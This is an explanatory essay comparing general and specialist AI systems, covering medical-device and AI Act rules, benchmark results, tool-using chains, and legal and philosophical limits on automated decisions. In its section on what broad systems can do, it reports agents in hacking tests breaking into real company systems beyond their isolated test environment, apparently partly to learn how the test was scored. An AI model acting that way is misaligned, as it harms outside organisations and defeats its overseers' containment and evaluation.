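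One argument for specialist systems is that building a narrow tool forces its developers to do much of the safety work. They have to define the task, collect examples with correct answers and count the errors, which lets them compare error rates for different groups of people. With a general model, an officer can write a prompt and start using it the same afternoon, even if no one has done this work.

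The rule is a sensible default, but Relins and Birks go too far in claiming that a force can't gather evidence about a general model before deploying it. The parcel company could gather such evidence for its complaints, and a force could do the same for a task with clear answers, such as picking out number plates from written reports. A narrow tool also offers less protection if its developers define the wrong task, as Epic's developers did with its first sepsis model.

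### Approval for an intended purpose

Medical device law assumes that a product has a definable use. In the European Union, a manufacturer must state a device's intended purpose, which is the use described in its label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. This purpose largely determines the device's risk class and therefore how much scrutiny it gets. For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, an independent body must assess the manufacturer's evidence before the product goes on sale. American regulators also review a device for a stated intended use.

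Suppose a company sells a program that marks possible fractures on X-rays of adult wrists for a radiologist to check. That is the program's intended purpose, which defines its scope in law. The company has to show that the program works on adult wrists, and the approval covers only that use. A hospital that uses the program on a child's ankle can't rely on the approval or the evidence behind it.

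The EU's AI Act applies the same idea by classing systems as high-risk mainly according to their purpose, such as sorting job applications, judging whether someone can repay a loan, or acting as a safety component in certain products. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must consider the risks of the system's intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

A general-purpose model does not fit this procedure, because its maker cannot gather evidence for every use. The maker can also say that its chatbot is not for diagnosis, which generally keeps it outside medical-device law even though doctors ask it about their patients. The AI Act partly addresses this by giving makers of general-purpose models separate duties, such as documenting the model. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A business that uses a general system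 for a high-risk purpose can also legally become its provider. Once the high-risk rules apply, an employer who uses a chatbot to rank job applicants could be responsible for showing that it does this properly, despite being unable to examine the underlying model.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the Act puts more restrictions on some specialised models than on general ones. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on eyes. The comparison is only partly fair, because a general system used to rank applicants would face the same high-risk rules as a specialised one. But the maker of a specialised system has to prepare evidence before selling it for that purpose, whereas a general system may be in thousands of offices before anyone asks whether it is fit for a given use.

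### Facts that a specialist never receives

The best reason to prefer a general system is that it can use information nobody planned for. Suppose a program calculates a drug dose from a patient's age, weight and kidney function. A nurse has noted that the patient vomits after every tablet. The program has no field for this, so it recommends the tablets anyway. A general model can read the note and suggest an injection. This is a broken-leg case, like that of the cholera patient whom MYCIN mishandled.

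A system that reads everything can also find bad reasons to depart from a good rule, as people do. The hospital could let the general model flag possible exceptions to the calculated dose without changing the dose, and record how often a pharmacist agrees. If most of the exceptions prove irrelevant, the hospital would do better to rely on the program and have the model look only for a few known problems.

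### Tests of general models against specialised ones

General models sometimes beat specialised ones even at the specialist's own task. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two models on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI entered a specialised version of its o1 model in the contest. Engineers had designed a procedure specifically for the contest to choose which of the model's many candidate programs to submit. The system finished in the 49th percentile, and reached the gold-medal standard only when OpenAI later allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50. A newer general model, o3, reached that standard with 50 submissions per problem and without the special procedure.

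The result shows that a later general model can overtake a specialised one, but not that specialising o1 was a mistake, since o3 was also a more advanced model. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) found a similar pattern in medicine when it tested models on illustrated questions from the Korean medical licensing exam. Lingshu-32B, a general model with additional medical training, scored 66.1 per cent, 3.1 points more than the general model its developers had started from. But Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, a newer general model of the same nominal size, scored 83.7 per cent, 20.7 points more than that same starting model.

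Other medical comparisons mostly favour general models too. *Sage-Med* (2026) compared 22 medical models with 29 general ones on 45 benchmarks and found that the medical models still trailed the best general ones. Size explains part of the gap, but *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) compared two pairs of similar-sized models and found the general one better on every type of image. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), a test on photographs of wounds, ChatGPT scored 72.5 per cent and Claude 62.1, both ahead of the specialised models. Neither version of Google's medical model MedGemma beat Gemma 3, the general model it is based on. *HIVMedQA* (2025) also found that medical training gave no advantage on questions about HIV, except for MedGemma, which often came second. One explanation it offers is that training on a narrow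 set of medical texts can make a model worse at understanding ambiguous questions.

Specialist models still lead general ones at reading computed tomography (CT) scans, which combine many X-ray images to show the body in three dimensions. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that small MedGemma models with four billion parameters were much better at identifying abnormalities on CT scans than Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model, even though the scans came from a collection that MedGemma had not trained on. But the extra training left MedGemma 1.5 worse than Gemma 3 on general knowledge. Google was testing its own products, but *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) found a similar trade-off when models had to judge whether two medical images lined up. Models tuned for one version of the task matched or beat the leading general models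 on it, but were less able to handle other versions.

The specialist medical systems in these tests are all language models with extra training. The system in the Swedish breast-screening trial was instead built only to assess mammograms, and none of these results suggests that a general model could replace it.

### Two contradictory tests of clinical answers

Tests of models that answer doctors' questions have produced opposite results. OpenEvidence is a language model designed to answer such questions from the medical literature. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three general models on 620 real questions from doctors. In the study, 149 American doctors compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty without knowing which system had written them. The table shows each system's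 win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence's lead is large, though many comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, for example, doctors judged it more accurate in 45 per cent of comparisons, less accurate in 15 per cent and about equal in the rest. GPT-5.5's shorter answers may have lowered its ratings, because doctors rated every system better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one.

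OpenEvidence also ran the survey, although the researchers were independent of the company and had agreed on the plan with it. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and about one in eighty completed the evaluation. The questions came from its own users, who may ask it the kinds of questions it answers well. On a separate set of questions, its lead in accuracy fell to 14.1 points.

Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, describes a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, that reached the opposite conclusion. Three general models beat both OpenEvidence and a rival clinical tool from UpToDate. Much of the test came from public benchmarks, and peer reviewers objected that the general models might have been trained on the answers. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real ones from doctors and had 12 doctors assess the answers, and the general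 models won again. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. The researchers stand by the study and say they disclosed their interests properly.

The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues note that the NYU questions came from a version of ChatGPT that the institution provided for its staff, while their own came from OpenEvidence. In each study, the type of tool whose users had supplied the questions performed better. Doctors may well use the two types for different purposes. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model for a second opinion. If other doctors do the same, both studies could be right about their own questions, though neither measured whether patients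 did better.

### Broad subjects and a narrow output

Some new systems are general in one respect and narrow in another. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, accepts questions on any subject but can only choose from a list, answer true or false, or give a rating. In October 2026, *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues) tested Jev and similar models on 11,257 questions in ten fields.

Jev answered 78.4 per cent of the choice and true-or-false questions correctly, close to the 80.9 per cent scored by GPT-6-Luna, the most accurate language model tested. Decision models did best when the answer was in the material supplied, as in questions about a long document. In medicine, finance and law, the best decision model was three to six points behind the best language model. A firm could reasonably use a decision model to check whether a contract contains a particular clause, but would have less reason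 to trust its answer on whether a court would enforce that clause.

Jev's stated confidence also matched its accuracy on these questions better than that of any ordinary language model. But it was badly overconfident when Duan and colleagues gave it 100 problems whose true probabilities could be worked out from the numbers in the question. Jev picked the most likely of four outcomes every time, but on average it gave that outcome a probability of 89 per cent when the true figure was 36. A firm that refers decisions to a person whenever the machine's chance of error exceeds 20 per cent would not refer such an answer, because its chance of being wrong would appear to be 11 per cent when it was really 64. Good calibration on questions with settled answers therefore does not guarantee good calibration on forecasts.

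### What a broad system can do

The tests above compare how well systems answer questions, but general systems can also act in more ways than specialists. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

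Both companies were testing hacking, so these incidents are weak evidence of what an office assistant would do. But they show that breadth adds risk, because it increases what a system can do as well as what it can understand. Stockfish can only choose chess moves, however badly its makers describe its goal. An agent that can write programs, read technical manuals and send messages can find a way to act that nobody listed when giving it the task. The ability to read a nurse's note also helps a system recognize a password left in a file.

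This makes limits on access both more important and harder to enforce. The agents in the July test were supposed to be isolated from one another and from other companies' systems. A simple barrier is enough for a dose calculator, which will never look for a way around it, but a capable agent can search for weak points. Engineers should test whether the barrier withstands that kind of search.

### A general model with specialist tools

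Many designers combine the two types. A general model reads the request, calls a specialist program for the part that needs precision, and explains the result. In the dosing example, the model could read the notes, send the patient's weight and kidney function to the calculator, and report the calculator's recommendation to the doctor. This keeps the calculator's tested accuracy and adds the model's ability to detect the vomiting from the notes.

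The combination of model and calculator is usually less accurate than tests of the calculator alone suggest, because errors can arise at each step. Suppose the model chooses the right tool 97 per cent of the time, enters the right numbers 96 per cent of the time, and reports the result correctly 98 per cent of the time, while the calculator is right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the whole process is right about 90 per cent of the time. A hospital that had tested only the calculator would see about ten times as many errors as it expected.

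Duan and colleagues measured a similar effect when they split an agent's work between two models. The agent dealt with simulated customers of a shop and an airline over about 13 turns. In the ordinary version, one language model chose each action and filled in the details, such as an order number. In the mixed version, Jev chose the action and the language model filled in the details.

| | Language model alone | Jev and language model |
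|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Median time | 267 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time within which 95% of tasks ended | 696 seconds | 816 seconds |

The mixed version was faster on a typical task but failed more often, and its slowest attempts took longer. Some failures began when Jev chose the wrong action, and others when Jev chose well but the language model then entered the wrong details. After either kind of mistake, the agent often repeated searches and retried actions until it ran out of time. Over so many turns, a fall in reliability from 98.1 to 97.0 per cent per turn would be enough to explain the gap in success, if every turn had the same chance of ruining the task.

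Giving a model more tools can make it harder for the model to choose the right one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models in set-ups designed for one kind of task and then as general agents. Most did 10 to 30 per cent worse as general agents, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 did only 7 per cent worse. A company that needs a refund assistant may therefore get better results by giving a general model only refund tools, which also limits the damage the model can do.

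Relins and Birks would treat the whole chain as a general system if a general model performs any step in it. That is right for testing, because the hospital needs to know how often the final recommendation is correct. But engineers can use the specialist parts to stop some of the general model's mistakes. For example, the dose calculator can reject a weight of 700 kilograms. It will accept 70 kilograms for a patient who weighs 50, so another program should check the weight against the patient's record first.

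## Decisions that accuracy alone does not settle

When a machine is right more often than a person, there is a strong case for letting it decide, but some writers think people should make certain decisions anyway. Sometimes their reason is that machines lack an ability, such as understanding how a ten-year sentence will affect a prisoner's children. A more general machine might acquire that ability, which would remove the objection. At other times their reason is that the decision requires something ability can't provide, such as the right to make it. A locksmith's skill, for example, doesn't entitle him to enter a stranger's house.

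### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum became a critic of AI after seeing how readily people confided in his chatbot Eliza. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, deciding is a form of computation that people can ultimately program, while choosing comes from judgement, which can take account of emotions and other non-mathematical factors. For example, a satnav can decide on the quickest route to a hospital, but a person chooses whether to visit an aunt there.

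Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, including making legal and psychiatric judgements, whether or not they can (preface reprinted in *Computers and People*, 1976). He accepted that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions in such cases, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024).

A correct verdict can have an unacceptable basis. In an example similar to one the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used in the 1970s, 1,000 people watch a concert for which the organiser sold only 100 tickets. A computer that found every spectator guilty of sneaking in would be right nine times in ten. Few people would accept its verdicts, because the evidence against the 900 who sneaked in applies equally to the 100 who paid. But a machine that examined film of the entrance would have evidence about each person, so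 the objection is to a bad method, not to machines in general.

Weizenbaum's own reasons were more varied. One was that nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, so people should not yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. This objection is based on a missing ability, so it would no longer apply if someone built a wise machine.

*A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum's reply to a hostile review, gives another reason. He saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer could become, but he thought it would learn about the world through different experiences from ours, so its intelligence would always be alien in some human affairs. Language models weaken this argument because they learn from an enormous record of what people have written about their lives, though they have never been ill or lost a parent themselves. But human judges also sentence people whose lives are very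 unlike their own, so anyone who relies on this argument needs to show that a difference in experience leads to worse decisions.

Weizenbaum objected to computer psychotherapy no matter how capable the program was. McCarthy could see nothing wrong with it if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the brain, also "cures" some disorders, and that the harm done by a cure matters. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. If he was right, a more capable program would not prevent this harm, and might do more of it by attracting more patients.

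However, this is a claim about what happens to patients, and Weizenbaum offered no evidence for it. Some patients may find it easier to tell a machine something shameful, and feel no less human afterwards. The objection also seems weaker when the patient has chosen the program over a human therapist, a choice that defendants don't have with judges.

### Reckoning and judgement

In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith draws a related distinction between reckoning and judgement. Reckoning is the manipulation of representations, such as sentences, numbers or images, and Smith thinks all AI so far does only this. Judgement also requires a commitment to the world that the representations describe. If his coffee cup seemed to jump two inches into the air, Smith would not believe it, because he holds what he perceives to a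 standard of what is possible. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had knocked the desk.

Smith adds that a system with judgement must have something at stake and care whether it is right. He compares this with childcare, where a child left in charge might allow a disaster and then protest that she had done everything she was told. Parents entrust children to adults because no list of instructions can cover everything that matters.

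Machines have some of the ability that the coffee cup illustrates. A navigation program, for example, can reject a satellite reading that puts a car in the middle of a lake. This falls far short of Smith's readiness to question his whole way of describing a situation, but a more general machine could plausibly come closer.

Someone can know a great deal about babies without caring about them. One reason to want a babysitter who cares is that she will probably act well when something unexpected happens. If that were the only reason, a machine that protected children just as reliably would be just as good. But people may also think that those affected by a grave decision are owed a decision-maker who cares about it. A family might object to a machine ending a relative's treatment even if they agreed that the treatment should end, and making the machine more accurate would not resolve their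 objection.

Smith's distinction is hard to use for dividing up work, because he gives no test for which tasks need judgement. He also describes what humans have "at their best", whereas an employer or a court has to rely on whoever is available. A radiologist reading her two-hundredth scan of the day may be doing something close to reckoning. The AI system in the Swedish breast-screening trial did not care about anything, but screening with its help found more cancers.

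### Prediction and the value of outcomes

Economists have a version of the distinction that is easier to apply. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) treat recent AI as a cheaper way to make predictions, which estimate facts about the world. They use "judgement" to mean working out the payoffs, or how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation.

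A bank that knew whether a card payment was genuine or fraudulent would know whether to approve it. When the bank is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it would be to refuse a genuine payment or approve a fraudulent one.

Suppose a model gives two £100 payments the same 10 per cent chance of fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank £100. One customer is shopping at home and has another card, so refusing a genuine payment costs the bank only £5 from the customer's annoyance. The other is trying to buy petrol at night in a foreign country, and wrongly refusing her payment costs £40, counting the harm to her and the risk of losing her as a customer.

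| Customer | Average cost of approving | Average cost of refusing | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper at home | 0.1 × £100 = £10 | 0.9 × £5 = £4.50 | Refuse |
| Stranded driver | 0.1 × £100 = £10 | 0.9 × £40 = £36 | Approve |

The forecast is the same, but the right decisions are opposite. Refusing is better whenever a wrong refusal costs less than about £11.

Agrawal and colleagues also show that a prediction may be worthless without judgement. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely conditions and can have an operation or do nothing. Doing nothing is worth 0. For each condition, the operation would be worth either +10 or −10 to her, considering the pain, the risk and what she wants to do with her life. Before she has thought about it, she puts the chance of +10 at 40 per cent for each condition, independently.

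| What she has | Average result |
|---|---|
| Neither a diagnosis nor a view of the payoffs | 0 |
| A perfect diagnosis only | 0 |
| A view of the payoffs only | 1.6 |
| Both | 4 |

If she knows only the diagnosis, the operation is still worth −2 on average, so she doesn't have it. If she knows only the payoffs, she has the operation if it would be good for her in both conditions, which happens 16 per cent of the time. If she knows both, she has it whenever it would be good for her actual condition. The diagnosis is therefore worth 2.4 once she has thought about the payoffs, but nothing before then. Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement generally support each other in this way, as long as judgement is not too difficult.

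Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can supply judgement, because machines had no way to work out what humans value. That is less true now than in 2018, because companies now train language models on people's ratings of answers. A model might also estimate how many customers leave a bank after a wrongly refused payment, which is a question of fact. Machines can therefore acquire much of what Agrawal and colleagues call judgement.

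A model that had read the patient's diaries might correctly predict that she would refuse the operation, but a surgeon still has to ask her, because a prediction cannot substitute for her consent. The stranded driver has no similar right to decide what the bank approves, although she may have a complaint if the bank ignores the harm to her.

In IVY's *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes decisions based on fact from decisions based on judgement. He would let a machine diagnose a tumour if it were more accurate than a person. He would leave immigration policy to people, as well as conflicts such as that between one neighbour's right to play music and another's right to quiet, because these have no factual answer. Machines might then apply the rules people set and refer hard cases back to them.

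A reader's comment on the essay points out that driverless cars might kill fewer people overall than human drivers do, and a society could still find the deaths they caused less acceptable. Even the choice between two safety records can therefore depend on values. The decision about the tumour also depends on values once the question changes from whether it is cancerous to whether to remove it. Dividing a decision into its parts is more practical than sorting whole decisions into factual ones and human ones. For example, a program can estimate the chance of cancer while the patient decides what risk she will accept.

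Some choices remain hard even when the payoffs are stated carefully. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) deals with options that are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose someone cannot rank a career in law above or below one in music. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year from law would make law better, but most people in that position would still be unable to rank them. A program that gives every option one score can't represent this, because two scores must be either different or equal.

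The paper argues that AI systems cannot identify such cases, but that this alone is no reason to object to them. Ordinary computer programs can't either, and people have long used those without complaint. The paper also argues that the problem is more noticeable with AI, because AI systems are often more general and people supervise them less directly. This looks like a design limitation that engineers could reduce. A program could detect a hard choice by keeping several rankings, one for each reasonable way of weighing money against enjoyment, and checking whether they differ. If they did, it could leave the decision to the user.

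### What institutions need from a decision-maker

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that an algorithm that takes over a social role also takes on that role's requirements. They imagine a bank whose program recommends which mortgage applications to approve. The program never sees an applicant's race, but its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. When the bank submits ten applicants who appear equally qualified, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black applicants. It might be using addresses, for instance by marking down people who were born in or used to live in very poor areas. An auditor might discover this in a program that follows a readable series of questions, but could find it nearly impossible in a complicated neural network.

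People subject to automated decisions ask for predictability as well as transparency, and engineers can easily undervalue predictability. Judges in many legal systems follow earlier rulings, even ones they might now improve on, so that people can sign contracts knowing how a court will interpret them. Suppose a lender replaces its model every month and each version is slightly more accurate. A couple saving for a house could meet the requirements in March and fail them in April without doing anything differently. They might reasonably prefer a less accurate rule that stays the same for a year.

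An automated system must also resist manipulation. A luggage scanner, for example, has to detect weapons even when someone is searching for an object that will hide a pistol placed beside it. A high score on ordinary luggage does not show that it can, just as KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not reveal its weakness.

Finally, someone has to answer for errors. In a 1972 passage that Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023) reproduces, Weizenbaum wrote that if no human is responsible for "what the machine says", people have no basis on which to challenge it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that giving an official the power to override the machine may not help. Her superiors will blame her if she overrides it and is wrong, but she can blame the machine if she follows it and it is wrong, so she may follow it even when she thinks it is probably mistaken.

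Better engineering may make systems transparent, predictable and resistant to manipulation. Answerability depends on the organisation, since nobody can sue or dismiss even a very general machine. The bank can meet this requirement with its present software by naming a manager who must review complaints and correct mistakes. It would also have to judge her overrides by the information she had at the time, so that overriding the software isn't riskier for her than doing nothing.

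### Objections to predicting what individuals will do

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) makes a more specific case against systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to a person and base a decision about them on the prediction, such as jailing defendants predicted to miss court or rejecting job applicants predicted to perform badly. Supporters usually defend these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but the paper argues that they tend to fail by those standards.

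An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose two defendants each have a 40 per cent chance of missing court. One is planning to leave the country, and the other has no money for the bus. Jail would get both to court, but a reminder and bus fare might be enough for the second. The risk score is correct for both, but it doesn't show why each might miss court, so a court relying on the score alone would have no reason to treat them differently.

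Developers often can't measure what they care about. A court may want to know who will commit a crime, but its records contain arrests. If police patrol one district twice as heavily as another, people there may be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and a model trained on arrests will rate them as more dangerous. Its measured accuracy will look good because the test data contain the same distortion.

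A person's future may also be hard to predict from any available data. In *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe a competition in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about American families to predict outcomes such as children's school grades. The best entries predicted these outcomes only slightly better than a simple formula that used four facts.

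Wang, Kapoor and colleagues also point out that people change their behaviour to suit a model, that models may work less well for some groups, and that training data seldom match the conditions of use. A proper right of appeal is also expensive. If a benefits office saves £200,000 by replacing caseworkers with a program, but must spend £150,000 on caseworkers to hear appeals, its net saving is only £50,000.

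Many of these objections concern accuracy, so better data or testing could weaken them. Some apply equally to people. A judge reads the same arrest record as the algorithm, and in the New York bail study the algorithm chose better than the judges. A judge who considers only jail or release also overlooks the bus fare. That objection is to the options the court considers, and it applies whether a person or an algorithm makes the prediction.

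The case against prediction is stronger when there is a fair alternative that needs no forecast. A city with 50 flats for 500 families could use a model to find those who would benefit most. It could instead give priority to families with disabled children and hold a lottery for the remaining flats. The lottery would probably produce less benefit in total, but families could understand and check it, and they would have no reason to change their behaviour to improve their chances. A hospital choosing whom to treat first has no such alternative, because patients could die if it ignored the best forecast.

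### Whether people meet the same requirements

Defenders of automation reply that human decision-makers often fail these tests too. Bostrom and Yudkowsky agree that their criteria apply to humans, and note that modern bureaucrats often spread responsibility so widely that nobody can be blamed. Goldberg's clinicians were less consistent, and so less predictable, than formulas that imitated them. The neonatal nurses were very good at their work, but their judgments lacked transparency because they could not at first explain how they recognised an infection.

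A program is also easier to test for some kinds of unfairness. An auditor can submit the same mortgage application twice, changing only the address, and repeat this 10,000 times. A loan officer would notice the test by the second or third attempt. If the auditor finds a fault, the bank can correct it in every branch at once, whereas retraining hundreds of officers is slow and may not work.

But using one program everywhere also removes a protection that inconsistent people provide. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention an applicant frustrated that no bank in the world will lend to him and that nobody can find out why. Suppose each of five banks wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good applicants. If their mistakes were unrelated, all five would reject only one good applicant in 3,125. If they all used the same score, they would all reject one in five. Real loan officers share some prejudices, so the true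 difference is smaller. But each bank's accuracy would be the same in both cases, so measuring it would not reveal the problem.

The reply is therefore a good answer to anyone who keeps a decision with people only because they are people, but it does not justify replacing them with a machine that fails a requirement they met. If a firm replaced a manager who gave poor reasons with a program that gave none, the people affected would lose something even if the program's decisions were slightly better.

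### Where the law draws the line

European law restricts some automated decisions regardless of how accurate they are. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, put their side and contest the result.

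A German case tested the gap left by the word "solely". A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-rating agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA could claim that the bank had made the decision, but the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice in effect considered who had the real authority, and ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

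Adding a person at the end of an automated process does not necessarily satisfy the law either. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

Governments are still changing the rules on automated decisions. In 2025 Britain loosened its version of Article 22 to let organisations make more decisions by machine alone if they provide safeguards such as human review on request. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that a company can rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

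For high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively, but it does not reserve the decision for a person. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but an amending law that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

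The Act also bans a few uses of AI outright. Since February 2025, it has been illegal in the EU to use AI to assess someone's risk of committing a crime from profiling or personality traits alone. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime. The ban applies however accurate the system is, so it reflects an objection to the basis of the decision, much like Weizenbaum's.

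California adopted a law in September 2026 on dismissals decided by AI alone. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill on automated decisions at work, objecting that its notification rules would cover businesses using even the most innocuous tools.

None of these limits depends mainly on how general the machine is. A spreadsheet that automatically rejects loan applicants by adding up points can fall under Article 22, while a far more general model that recommends films normally does not. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use, and does not list generality as a factor. This is sensible because losing a job is equally serious whether a simple formula or a language model caused it.

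General systems still make such rules harder to follow. An employer that buys a program for choosing whom to dismiss knows it is automating dismissals and can ask a lawyer first. But a manager with a general assistant can paste in twelve staff reviews, ask which two people to let go, and copy the answer into a letter, and nobody else in the firm may know a machine made the decision.
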